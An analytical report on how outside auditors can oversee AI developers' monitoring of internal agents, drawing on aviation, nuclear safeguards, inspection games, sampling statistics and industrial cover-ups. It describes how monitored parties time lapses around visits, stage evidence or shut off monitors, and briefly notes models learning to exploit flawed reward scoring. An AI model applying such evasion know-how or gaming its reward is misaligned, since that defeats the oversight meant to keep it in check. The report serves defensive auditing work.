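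*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports results for 4,532 flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. About 80 per cent of the flights had at least one crew error, and the average was three. Crews failed to notice or respond to about 45 per cent of these errors. About a third of flights entered an undesired aircraft state. On 5 per cent of flights, the approach to landing was unstable, meaning the aircraft was outside the airline's limits. Crews abandoned the landing, as they should have, in only one in twenty of those cases.

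Voluntary reports could not have produced the 45 per cent figure, because a crew cannot report an error it never noticed. Flight-recorder data can show an unstable approach but cannot easily show whether the crew knew about it or what they said to each other before continuing. Nearly all of these flights presumably landed safely, so an accident investigator would not have looked at them either.

The evidence that LOSA makes flying safer is weaker. Continental changed its training and procedures after its 1996 audit, and its 2000 audit found 70 per cent fewer approaches outside the limits. But the figure comes from a Continental manager, there was no comparison airline, and many other things could have changed in four years. Several people who report LOSA's results also belong to the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that helps airlines run these audits.

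An auditor could borrow much of LOSA's method for the alert desk, including the standard form, the trained observers, the spread of shifts and the count of how often reviewers depart from the procedure. LOSA's purpose, though, is to help an airline learn about itself. Most observers are the airline's own pilots, and the airline need not show the results even to the FAA. An auditor who checks a public claim has to report what the company does, good or bad. The auditor could still keep the promise to individuals by leaving reviewers' names out of the report while publishing that the desk closed 1 per cent of alerts unread. The right to refuse would be harder to keep, because the careless reviewers might be the ones who refuse.

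### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 a few minutes after take-off. The panel, called a door plug, filled an unused exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that during a repair at the factory, workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and never put them back (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Boeing had no record of who had worked on the plug, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*.

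In June 2024, the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, told a Senate committee that his agency had been "too focused on paperwork audits and not focused enough on inspections" (ABC News, *The head of the FAA says his agency was too hands-off*). The FAA put more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and of Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. The New York Times had reported in March that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks on 737 Max production in the FAA's special audit after the accident. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, called the results "major safety concerns", according to Roll Call's coverage of the hearing.

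Whitaker's statement is more credible because he was criticising his own agency, but he was also explaining a failure to angry senators, and promising more inspections was a convenient answer. The audit is also inconclusive. The FAA looked much harder after the accident, so some of what it found may be due to the extra effort rather than to the switch from reviewing paperwork to inspecting the factory floor.

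The missing bolts are a good case for observation because an inspector who watched many repairs could have noticed that workers often removed parts without filling in the paperwork, and suspected that some parts never went back. This is more plausible than the inspector seeing that the bolts were missing, which would have required standing next to this one aircraft, among the many Boeing builds, on the right day. A careful review of records could have raised the same suspicion. The workers had to open the plug to repair some rivets behind it, so the record of the rivet repair should have come with a record of the opening, and there was none.

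The FAA apparently knew something about the problem. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) concludes that the agency had been ineffective in making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" faults in its process for removing parts. The board faulted both the FAA's inspections and its audits. Adding inspectors helps little if a company can leave the same finding unresolved for years.

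### Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors, who have offices at the site they oversee, ought to have the best chance of noticing problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In one place, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

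Plant staff kept having to clean boric acid off equipment and replace filters clogged with rust. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew about some of this but did not recognise it as evidence that the reactor's lid was corroding. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the problem, and that its inspections had given it an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant. The operator later admitted that some of its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid.

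The inspectors' presence helped very little here. They could not see the lid while the reactor was running, so they depended partly on what the company told them, as an auditor of records does. The evidence they could see looked like routine maintenance. An auditor at the alert desk might similarly notice that someone restarts a crashed logging program every morning, ask about it in the first week, and consider it normal by the second month. If the program crashes whenever an agent is unusually active, the most important logs will be missing.

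Staying longer does not help an observer who lacks the expertise to interpret a sign of trouble. Davis-Besse is only one case, so it cannot show how often resident inspectors miss serious problems, and the problems they catch early seldom become well known. But it does show that having an auditor on site does not guarantee that someone will notice a serious problem.

### When the auditor gets too close

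Staying longer may also make an auditor less willing to object. Resident auditors eat with the company's staff, rely on them for information and may come to see the company's problems as its managers do. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator starts to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, and this can happen without bribery.

The best-known evidence comes from bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept teams of supervisors at the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its oversight. His 2009 report, based on interviews with Fed staff, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up within the Fed. Some avoided confrontation because they feared the banks would share less information. One interviewee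 had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job, the full length of METR's visit to Anthropic.

Beim's evidence is candid but limited. He interviewed people at one institution who were looking back on a disaster, and he had no comparison group of supervisors who only visited. Deference within the Fed would probably have weakened visiting supervisors' findings too. Fear of losing access is still a serious concern for AI auditors, because a developer that hosts them voluntarily can decline to invite them back, whereas a bank must let its supervisors in. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one pressure, but it still depends on companies for access and for free use of their models.

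One common reply is to rotate auditors, replacing each after a fixed term with someone who has no friends at the company. The newcomer then has to learn the company's systems from scratch, so rotation loses some of the benefit of a long stay. Staggered terms would reduce this loss, since an auditor who knows the systems could overlap with one who still finds them strange.

Charnock et al. propose that colleagues who are not embedded with the developer periodically review the resident's findings. This would help against a resident who plays down a finding, but less against one who no longer notices a problem and so leaves it out of the notes. It would also help if an outside reviewer spent a few days watching the work directly. Similarly, the FAA's guide to LOSA recommends that pilots from other airlines make up 10 to 20 per cent of the observers, because they pick up hazards to which the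 airline's own staff have become "blind". The FAA bases this on experience, not on a measured effect.

The prospect of a job at the company can also influence an auditor. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods for embedded auditors mainly to protect trade secrets, but they would also weaken an auditor's incentive to please a future employer.

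### How long should an auditor stay?

In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, compare three arrangements.

| Presence | When it ends | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | On an agreed date | Both sides can plan staff and costs, so a company may agree more readily | Time may run out before the auditor can reach a confident conclusion; nobody looks between visits |
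| Flexible | When the auditor has completed agreed tests or gathered enough evidence | The auditor can pursue surprises and repeat a test that went wrong | Costs are hard to predict; the two sides may disagree about what is enough; gaps remain between visits |
| Continuous | It has no planned end | The auditor sees changes as they happen and can check that repairs last | It ties up scarce auditors and company staff; closeness threatens independence |

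The Hugging Face investigation shows a problem with fixed periods. If it had ended after the two days first planned, the investigators would not have received the transcripts that made their set nearly complete. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but under a strict fixed term it could have declined. A flexible arrangement would set the conditions for an extension in advance, perhaps with a maximum length so that neither side makes an open-ended commitment.

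Charnock and colleagues favour continuous presence because developers' internal systems change quickly. A company may give its agents a new tool or change a monitoring filter the week after the auditor leaves, and the published finding then describes a system that no longer exists. A permanent auditor could examine the change when it happens, test months later whether a repair still works, and start investigating an incident without first negotiating access or learning the systems. Periodic auditors also have to set up again for every visit. Where continuous presence is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes, but they do not consider this equivalent to continuous presence.

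Live observation has precedents outside AI. In the United States, a federal inspector has to be present whenever a plant slaughters animals for human food, and the regulator of national banks keeps examiners at those with more than $500 billion in assets. Within AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to hosting an external team with ongoing access.

The argument from speed is strong for monitoring settings and agents' permissions, but weaker for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release. Charnock and colleagues accept that continuous presence may not be worthwhile where periodic reviews give similar assurance, though they expect such cases to be uncommon. The evidence from AI cannot yet settle this, because both embedded assessments they describe were short. The case for permanent presence therefore rests on reasoning and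 on the record of other industries, which includes Davis-Besse and the New York Fed.

A continuous presence can also leave much of the work unobserved. An alert desk that runs around the clock has 21 eight-hour shifts a week, and one full-time auditor can watch about five. Who chooses those five shifts, and whether the desk's reviewers can predict them, may matter as much as how many years the auditor stays.

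## How large must a random sample be to catch a lapse?

An auditor who can watch only five of a desk's 21 weekly shifts, or read only a few hundred of its 10,000 alerts, needs to know how likely that sample is to include a lapse. If the auditor picks the sample at random, a short formula gives the answer before the audit starts. An audit's detection probability is the chance that it finds at least one instance of a lapse that exists.

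### Three hundred alerts

In the running example, staff closed 100 of 10,000 serious alerts without reading them, which is a lapse rate of 1 per cent. An auditor who draws one alert at random has a 99 per cent chance of getting one that somebody read. The chance that two draws both turn out fine is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent, and for n draws it is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. In all other cases the sample contains at least one unread alert. Writing p for the lapse rate gives:

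detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 alerts, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

| Alerts drawn | If 5% are unread | If 1% are unread | If 0.1% are unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Catching a lapse that is ten times rarer takes a sample about ten times larger. The length of the list hardly matters. If a developer had 10 million alerts and the same 1 per cent lapse rate, a random sample of 300 would still have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one lapse.

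The formula is slightly pessimistic because it treats each draw as if the auditor put the alert back afterwards. Nobody reads the same alert twice, so each good alert that the auditor removes makes the unread ones a little more common among the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, gives a formula for finite lists in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

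n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of defective ones, and β is the chance of missing all the defective ones that the inspector will accept. For the alert desk, with β at 5 per cent, the formula gives 296 alerts instead of 299. The correction matters more for short lists. If a small team had 200 alerts and left two unread, the simple formula would still give 299, more than exist, while the IAEA's formula gives 156.

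### What a clean sample shows

If the auditor reads n random alerts and finds nothing wrong, a rough upper limit on the lapse rate is 3/n, or 1 per cent for 300 alerts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the probability of a clean sample, which is (1 − p)^n for a lapse rate of p. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

The limit means that if the rate were above 1 per cent, at least 95 per cent of such samples would have produced a finding. The chance that the rate is below 1 per cent isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

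An auditor could therefore find no unread alerts in a sample of 300 even if 100 had gone unread, so a clean sample can't confirm the developer's claim that a person reads every alert. If the auditor and the developer had instead agreed to tolerate up to 1 per cent of alerts going unread, the clean sample would be decent evidence that the desk meets that limit.

Estimating the rate of lapses takes a larger sample than catching one. On average, a sample of 300 from the example contains three unread alerts. An auditor who finds exactly three would estimate a rate of 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or roughly 20 to 290 unread alerts. A single finding raises the upper limit from 3/n, the limit with no findings, to about 4.7/n, so one untraced message in METR's sample of 100 from the Hugging Face message board was consistent with a true share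 of almost 5 per cent.

### Why the real chance may be lower

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the auditor recognises every unread alert in the sample. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective, and its detection probability combines the two. Suppose the auditor can identify only half of the unread alerts from the transcript server's records, because reviewers opened the others for a few seconds without reading them. Recognisable lapses then make up 0.5 per cent of the list, and a sample of 300 alerts has about a 78 per cent chance of including one. The auditor would need to sample 598 alerts to restore the 95 per cent chance.

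The auditor may also accuse a reviewer wrongly. If the test misjudges 1 per cent of properly read alerts, a sample of 300 will produce about three false findings alongside the three real ones. The IAEA limits the equivalent risk in its statistical tests by setting a small false-alarm probability in advance, for example 1 per cent. Before reporting an apparent lapse, the auditor could ask the reviewer about it or look for a second record of it.

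A random sample of any size will miss lapses outside the sampling frame, for example because one research team's agents run on a separate system. Charnock and colleagues note that developers do not currently disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor, so an outsider can't tell from published figures how much of it a sample could cover.

A gap in the sampling frame may be deliberate. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, that an inspected party might tamper with the population being sampled to make a violation harder to detect. As a simple precaution, the auditor can copy the full list before drawing any numbers, because a manager who knows which 300 alerts the auditor will read has time to alter them.

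The formula also assumes that the auditor draws alerts one by one from the whole list. Drawing a few shifts and reading every alert in them is often more convenient, but it can make the audit much more likely to miss a lapse. The desk works 273 shifts in a quarter and handles about 37 alerts in each, so eight random shifts yield roughly 300 alerts. If all 100 unread alerts fell in three night shifts before a launch, the chance that the eight include at least one of those nights is under 9 per cent, not the 95 per cent that the formula gives for 300 alerts drawn individually.

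### Rare alerts that matter most

A lapse rate treats every alert as equally important. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 alerts concern agents with access to the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Suppose also that staff left ten of those 200 alerts unread. A random sample of 300 will contain only about six of the 200, and its chance of including at least one of the ten unread alerts is about 26 per cent.

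In **stratified sampling**, the auditor divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The auditor might read 100 of the 200 sensitive alerts and 200 of the other 9,800. The chance of catching at least one of the ten unread sensitive alerts then rises above 99.9 per cent. The chance of catching at least one of the 90 unread alerts in the larger group is about 84 per cent, which seems a reasonable trade-off. Reading all 200 sensitive alerts would raise the chance in that group further, but it would leave only 100 draws for the rest and reduce the chance there to about 60 per cent.

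The auditor must then weight the results. If 5 of the 100 sensitive alerts and 2 of the 200 others were unread, adding them up would give 7 in 300, or 2.3 per cent, which counts the sensitive alerts far too heavily. Scaling each group up to its real size gives about 108 unread alerts in 10,000, or 1.1 per cent.

Stratification only works if the auditor can tell in advance which alerts are likely to matter. If only one alert in the quarter recorded an agent copying the weights, and it looked like all the others, a random sample of 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of including it. A 95 per cent chance would require a sample of 9,500. Instead of drawing a sample that large, the auditor might as well check the whole list, by software if necessary, or search for signs of that particular event.

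This problem arises in a milder form in the Hugging Face transcripts. The roughly 1,300 transcripts contain three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, so a random sample of 100 would have had only a 21 to 38 per cent chance of including even one. The same arithmetic applies to a company's own monitoring. In the part of Anthropic's operations where monitoring sampled 0.2 per cent of activity, misconduct would have to leave about 1,500 separate traces for monitoring to have a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one.

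### Random visits

To observe work live, an auditor has to sample moments instead of documents. If a lapse lasts d days and leaves no trace, and the auditor visits on k randomly chosen days in the year, then:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − d/365)^k

Four visits a year give about a 14 per cent chance of catching a 14-day lapse, and twelve give about 37 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 77 visits. The formula assumes that an auditor who visits during the lapse would notice it and that staff do not hide it.

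If a lapse leaves a record, a visitor can detect it after it has ended. The IAEA bases its calculation on how long the evidence of an event persists, which can be much longer than the event itself. If the desk keeps its logs for 90 days, a visitor can find evidence of a two-week lapse at any time in a 104-day window.

| How long the evidence lasts | 4 visits a year | 12 visits | 52 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
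| 3 days (three bad nights, no trace) | 3% | 9% | 35% |
| 14 days (two-week lapse, no trace) | 14% | 37% | 87% |
| 104 days (two-week lapse, logs kept for 90 days) | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Four visits with 90-day logs are much better than twelve without them, so an auditor with a small budget might do more good by asking the developer to keep its logs longer than by asking for more visits. Longer logs don't help with lapses that no log records, and a lapse found months later may already have done its damage. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections with a "critical time", the longest a violation may go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For an alert about an agent copying files, the critical time might be an hour. No realistic schedule of visits would be fast enough to catch a lapse in that time, so visits could only test whether the desk itself responds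 fast enough.

A full-time auditor who watches 65 of the 273 shifts in a quarter, picked at random, has a 56 per cent chance of being present on at least one of the three bad nights. That is better than an occasional visitor's chance, but perhaps lower than one would expect.

Random dates can bunch together and leave long gaps. Twelve evenly spaced visits a year would have about a 46 per cent chance of catching the two-week lapse that leaves no trace, compared with 37 per cent for random dates, provided that nobody timed the lapse to avoid the visits. But staff would soon work out when the next visit was due. Visiting on one random day in each calendar month gives a chance of between 41 and 46 per cent, though after an early visit staff know there won't be another until the next month.

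*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) compares such schedules for the IAEA, whose random inspections take place at a random date and time with short notice. For each schedule, the paper derives the probability of detecting misuse of a nuclear facility before the traces disappear. It recommends the schedule with the highest probability unless the inspectorate has other constraints, such as a limit on the number of inspections or a wish to be as unpredictable as possible.

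### When the developer plans around the audit

The calculations so far are based on a fixed lapse rate, which makes sense if alerts go unread because reviewers are tired. But a developer that skips reviews on purpose can look at the audit plan before deciding how many to skip. If the auditor always reads 300 alerts, the developer might leave only ten unread, and the auditor would miss all ten about three times in four.

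An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and treats the general problem as an extension of a statistical test. It also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

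In the simplest version, the developer gains g from a violation that nobody detects and loses b from one that the auditor detects, compared with following the rules. If the detection probability is P, the violation is worth (1 − P) × g − P × b on average. It stops being profitable when:

P ≥ g/(g + b)

Suppose that leaving alerts unread during a busy launch would save the developer $100,000 in reviewers' time, but that cancelled contracts would leave it $900,000 worse off overall if the auditor found out. The developer's expected gain falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches 100,000/1,000,000, or 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of alerts are unread, a random sample of 11 is enough to reach that threshold. If discovery left the developer only $25,000 worse off overall, the threshold would be 80 per cent and the auditor would need to sample 161 alerts. If discovery left it no worse off,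 only certain detection would remove the expected gain.

The result is very sensitive to b, which is hard to estimate. The model assumes that a penalty reliably follows detection, that the developer knows the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught, and that the company cares only about the average outcome. If customers or regulators reacted to only half of the auditor's findings, the threshold in the example would double to 20 per cent. The model also treats the company as one person. A manager who gets a bonus for launching on time may not lose anything when contracts are cancelled a year later, and a reviewer closing alerts at four in the morning is probably not weighing the risk of a penalty at all. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

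Dresher studied a harder problem, in which the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a period or a series of events. For example, an auditor can visit the desk only once in two weeks, and the staff can see whether the visit has happened. If the auditor always comes in the same week, staff can safely cut corners in the other.

The best plan is to visit in the first week with probability q and in the second week otherwise. Staff who cut corners in week one gain g with probability 1 − q and lose b with probability q. Staff who wait, and cut corners in week two only if the visit has already taken place, gain g with probability q. If g and b are equal, the auditor does best to set q at one third, which makes both tactics equally attractive. At any other value, staff could do better with one of them. Staff still gain a third of g on average, because one visit is too few to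 deter them. The auditor visits in the first week less than half the time because, after an early visit, staff know they can cut corners in the second week without being caught.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

Nuclear safeguards have used these ideas for decades. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how a group of experts advising the IAEA turned the agency's general objective into four numbers: how much missing material matters, how quickly inspectors should detect the loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The group submitted estimates for all four in 1977.

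The amount that matters is called a significant quantity. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which the IAEA considers that someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This determines D, the number of defective items in the sampling formula. If each container holds a lot of plutonium, a diverter needs to empty only a few, and inspectors must check more containers to find one. For a store of 500 equal containers, the formula gives:

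| Plutonium in each container | Containers a diverter must empty to get 8 kg | Sample for 50% detection | Sample for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 80 | 5 | 19 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 42 | 157 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 147 | 389 |

The inspectors start the calculation from the harm they want to prevent instead of an arbitrary lapse rate. An auditor of the alert desk could similarly ask how many alerts would have to go unread for the desk to miss something serious. If one would be enough, sampling is the wrong method for those alerts.

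A detection target can be well below 100 per cent. The IAEA's glossary, for example, mentions checking fresh fuel with a 50 per cent probability of detecting "gross defects", which are items missing all or most of their declared material. A diverter could instead take a little from many containers. More containers would then be defective, but a crude instrument might miss them all. Inspectors therefore divide their sample among several methods, some suited to gross defects and others to small discrepancies. Similarly, the auditor could use software to check all 10,000 alerts for unopened transcripts, and could read the reviewers' notes on 300 and carefully re-perform 30 reviews.

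*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and several American institutions, uses typical inspection data to simulate the detection probabilities that inspections actually achieve. An auditor could test a sampling plan in a similar way with little effort, by planting fake lapses in a copy of the alert log and counting how often the plan finds one.

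The timing of inspections matters too. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components would take about 7 to 10 days, compared with one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. Under its standard agreements, it ordinarily gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that hold plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice.

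At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections. The operator sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, so its account is already on record when the inspectors arrive. Plants could also cheat by "borrowing", in which one plant lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting both plants at almost the same time. A developer might similarly borrow experienced reviewers from another team for the day of an audit.

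These methods are a good model for auditing AI developers, with one large difference. Nuclear inspectors sample containers of a known material and have agreed amounts to look for, but nobody has defined how many unread alerts would count as significant.

### Random samples at AI developers

Charnock and colleagues propose that auditors draw a random sample of a developer's reinforcement-learning environments. These are practice tasks with automatic scoring, on which a model learns by trial and error. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Auditors would test each sampled environment directly to see whether a model can cheat in it or earn reward for behaviour the developer did not intend.

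Sampling makes this easier for developers to accept, because training data of this kind is valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the same point about training data, but notes that limiting downloads cannot protect secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a detail of an algorithm. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

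However, its own suggestions for early trials involve choosing material rather than drawing it at random. In one, the developer would share only the training data used between two saved versions of a model that behave very differently. This is a sensible way to look for the cause of a change, but the auditor would learn little about the rest of the training run. In another, the developer would run the auditor's automated checks and return only the most suspicious examples, so the auditor again could not tell how common the problem is.

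A random sample's chance of catching a fault depends on how widespread the fault is. Apollo Research distinguishes local problems, such as one broken scoring model, from a general pressure spread across hundreds of environments. A sample of 300 environments would very probably reveal a flaw that affects 5 per cent of them, but would probably miss a single broken environment among thousands. That environment might still matter a great deal if the model spent a large part of its training there. Sampling training episodes at random, then examining the environments they came from, would make heavily used environments more likely to be selected.

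Charnock and colleagues also mention a method for deployed models in which AI graders score large numbers of transcripts and people inspect a smaller sample. A random sample of flagged transcripts shows how often the graders flag harmless ones, but to learn what the graders miss, people also have to sample unflagged transcripts. Misses are likely to be rare. If one unflagged transcript in a thousand contained harmful behaviour, people would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

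For sampling in time, Charnock and colleagues describe unannounced spot checks on random dates within an agreed period. They expect these to be difficult to arrange, since auditors need vetting, company-managed devices and supervision, and a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run. They also think that surprise adds little where the developer could not easily manipulate the evidence beforehand. A developer probably could not easily alter the transcript server's record of past openings, but it could much more easily improve a reviewer's attention during the night shift for a day.

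## Do people behave differently when they know an auditor is coming?

Reactivity is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing someone is watching. Health researchers often call it the Hawthorne effect, although *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of being observed regarding hygiene routines* notes that they define the term inconsistently.

The prospect of an audit can change the work at an alert desk in three ways. Reviewers may read every alert only until the auditor leaves. Someone may stage the evidence, for instance by adding reading notes to old alerts or putting the best reviewers on duty for the visit. Or the desk may improve for good, because reviewers who expect a check at any time read their alerts all year.

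If staff behave well only during the audit or stage evidence for it, the auditor will report that the company's safety work is better than it is. Lasting improvements don't distort the report, and they may be the most useful thing an audit achieves. However, all three responses can look the same to the auditor during the visit.

To tell temporary good behaviour from lasting change or staging, the auditor needs records from times when nobody was watching. Suppose the transcript server shows that reviewers kept each transcript open for an average of four minutes during the visit, but only 40 seconds in the month before. If the average has fallen back to 40 seconds within a week, the good behaviour was temporary. If it is still four minutes after three months, the audit has probably changed how the reviewers work. Staging leaves different signs, such as a reading note dated March but typed the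 night before the visit.

### Clean hands and clean air

Hospitals have measured how much staff behaviour improves while an observer is present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports on an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where an electronic system in two rooms detected when staff should clean their hands and recorded whether they did. The system logged hand cleaning on 70.6 per cent of 490 occasions with a human observer present, and on 40.3 per cent of 26,421 occasions without one. The observers' own count was 64.7 per cent, so a hospital that relied on it would have overestimated how often staff usually cleaned their hands.

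The study covers two rooms in one hospital. The figure recorded without an observer comes from an enhanced version of the system that ran day and night. If the observers came mostly in the daytime and staff are less careful at night, time of day would explain part of the 30-point gap.

Staff also learn to recognise observers. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, a hospital employee who worked on such audits described a nurse who walked into a room and warned colleagues, "they're out there observing. Wash your hands". Another interviewee said their hospital used students as observers, but staff began to recognise them after about a month.

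According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect depends on how often staff have the chance to comply, how low compliance normally is and how easy compliance is. Reviewers at the alert desk can easily open a transcript, but reading long transcripts carefully for eight hours is hard. An auditor's presence might therefore get them to open every transcript without making them much better at noticing problems.

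Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found temporary good behaviour on a much larger scale. The US Clean Air Act requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a limit. Because daily measurement is expensive, many monitoring sites measure only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance for the whole year. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare those days with the five in between.

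Near these sites, the air contained 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. It disappeared when a monitor was no longer in use, and there was none at sites that measured every day. Differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time. Zou's explanation, that people cut pollution because of the monitoring, is therefore fairly convincing.

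The air really was cleaner on monitored days, so nobody had to falsify a reading. Local governments, which face penalties if their county exceeds the limit, may have helped to coordinate the cuts in pollution. On monitored days, they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public pollution warning, which asks residents to pollute less.

The average of 1.6 per cent includes cases where the effect was larger, and those matter most. If AI developers are similar, reactivity will be greatest when a company is close to failing its own standard, for example when unread alerts have piled up before a launch. An auditor who finds no reactivity in a quiet month should not assume there will be none in a busy one.

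People can also switch off the monitoring equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic. An auditor who finds a gap in a developer's logs should check whether it coincides with events the company might want to hide, though the gap may have an innocent cause.

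### Drug factories with and without notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects American drug factories without warning but has generally told foreign ones in advance. The law firm McGuireWoods reports, in *FDA to Expand Unannounced Inspections of Foreign Facilities*, that the agency has found signs of people removing paper records and deleting files during announced inspections abroad. The cases the FDA knows about are presumably the clumsier attempts to stage evidence.

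The obvious test is to inspect some factories with notice and some without, and compare the findings. The FDA has tried this twice. From January 2014 to August 2015, it cut the notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA ended the effort partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the results, so the attempt provides little evidence about whether notice changes behavior.

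The FDA began a better-designed pilot in March 2022 in India and China, which have more than a third of the foreign establishments that supply the US market, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). By May 2024, the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It plans about 250 announced and 250 unannounced inspections across the two countries. GAO reports that officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

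Early practical problems were minor. In two cases, inspectors arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another said it was not ready for inspection.

In January 2025, the FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. In May, it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad anyway. It justified this by saying that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though foreign firms received advance warning. This is a good reason to worry about foreign factories, but it doesn't show how much firms concealed because of the warning, since it compares different factories rather than inspections with and without notice.

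Under the pilot's definitions, an announced inspection gives the factory at least eight weeks' notice. An "unannounced" one can give up to 72 hours' notice, though some factories get less than an hour. In 72 hours, the manager of an alert desk could clear the backlog and brief the reviewers.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. The operator was Performance Coal Company, a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) investigated and concluded that the company had systematically hidden violations from inspectors.

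Federal law forbids giving advance notice of a mine inspection. But when inspectors drove onto the property, the security guards told a dispatcher, who warned the foremen underground by phone or radio. Several dispatchers testified that senior managers had ordered these warnings.

The crews had only a short time to prepare, but it was often enough. Miners told MSHA that they hung the curtains that guide fresh air more tightly before an inspector arrived. Managers also sent extra air to the section where the inspector was heading, which left less for miners working elsewhere. If a crew could not fix a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down so that the inspector never saw the section operating.

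The mine's official records were also incomplete. The law requires the company to keep a book, open to inspectors and miners, that lists every hazard its examiners find. The company recorded some hazards only in its internal production and maintenance reports. According to a maintenance report from 1 March 2010, the coal-cutting machine had run for the rest of a shift without eight of its water sprays, which help to prevent ignition. According to a production report from the next day, a crew had spent 25 minutes clearing methane, an explosive gas, from part of the mine. The company entered neither hazard in the required book. MSHA concluded that the same machine, with seven sprays missing, probably ignited the methane on 5 April.

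Miners could also have told inspectors about this, but managers threatened people who stopped production to fix hazards. MSHA had a hotline for anonymous complaints, yet it received no complaint about conditions underground for almost four years.

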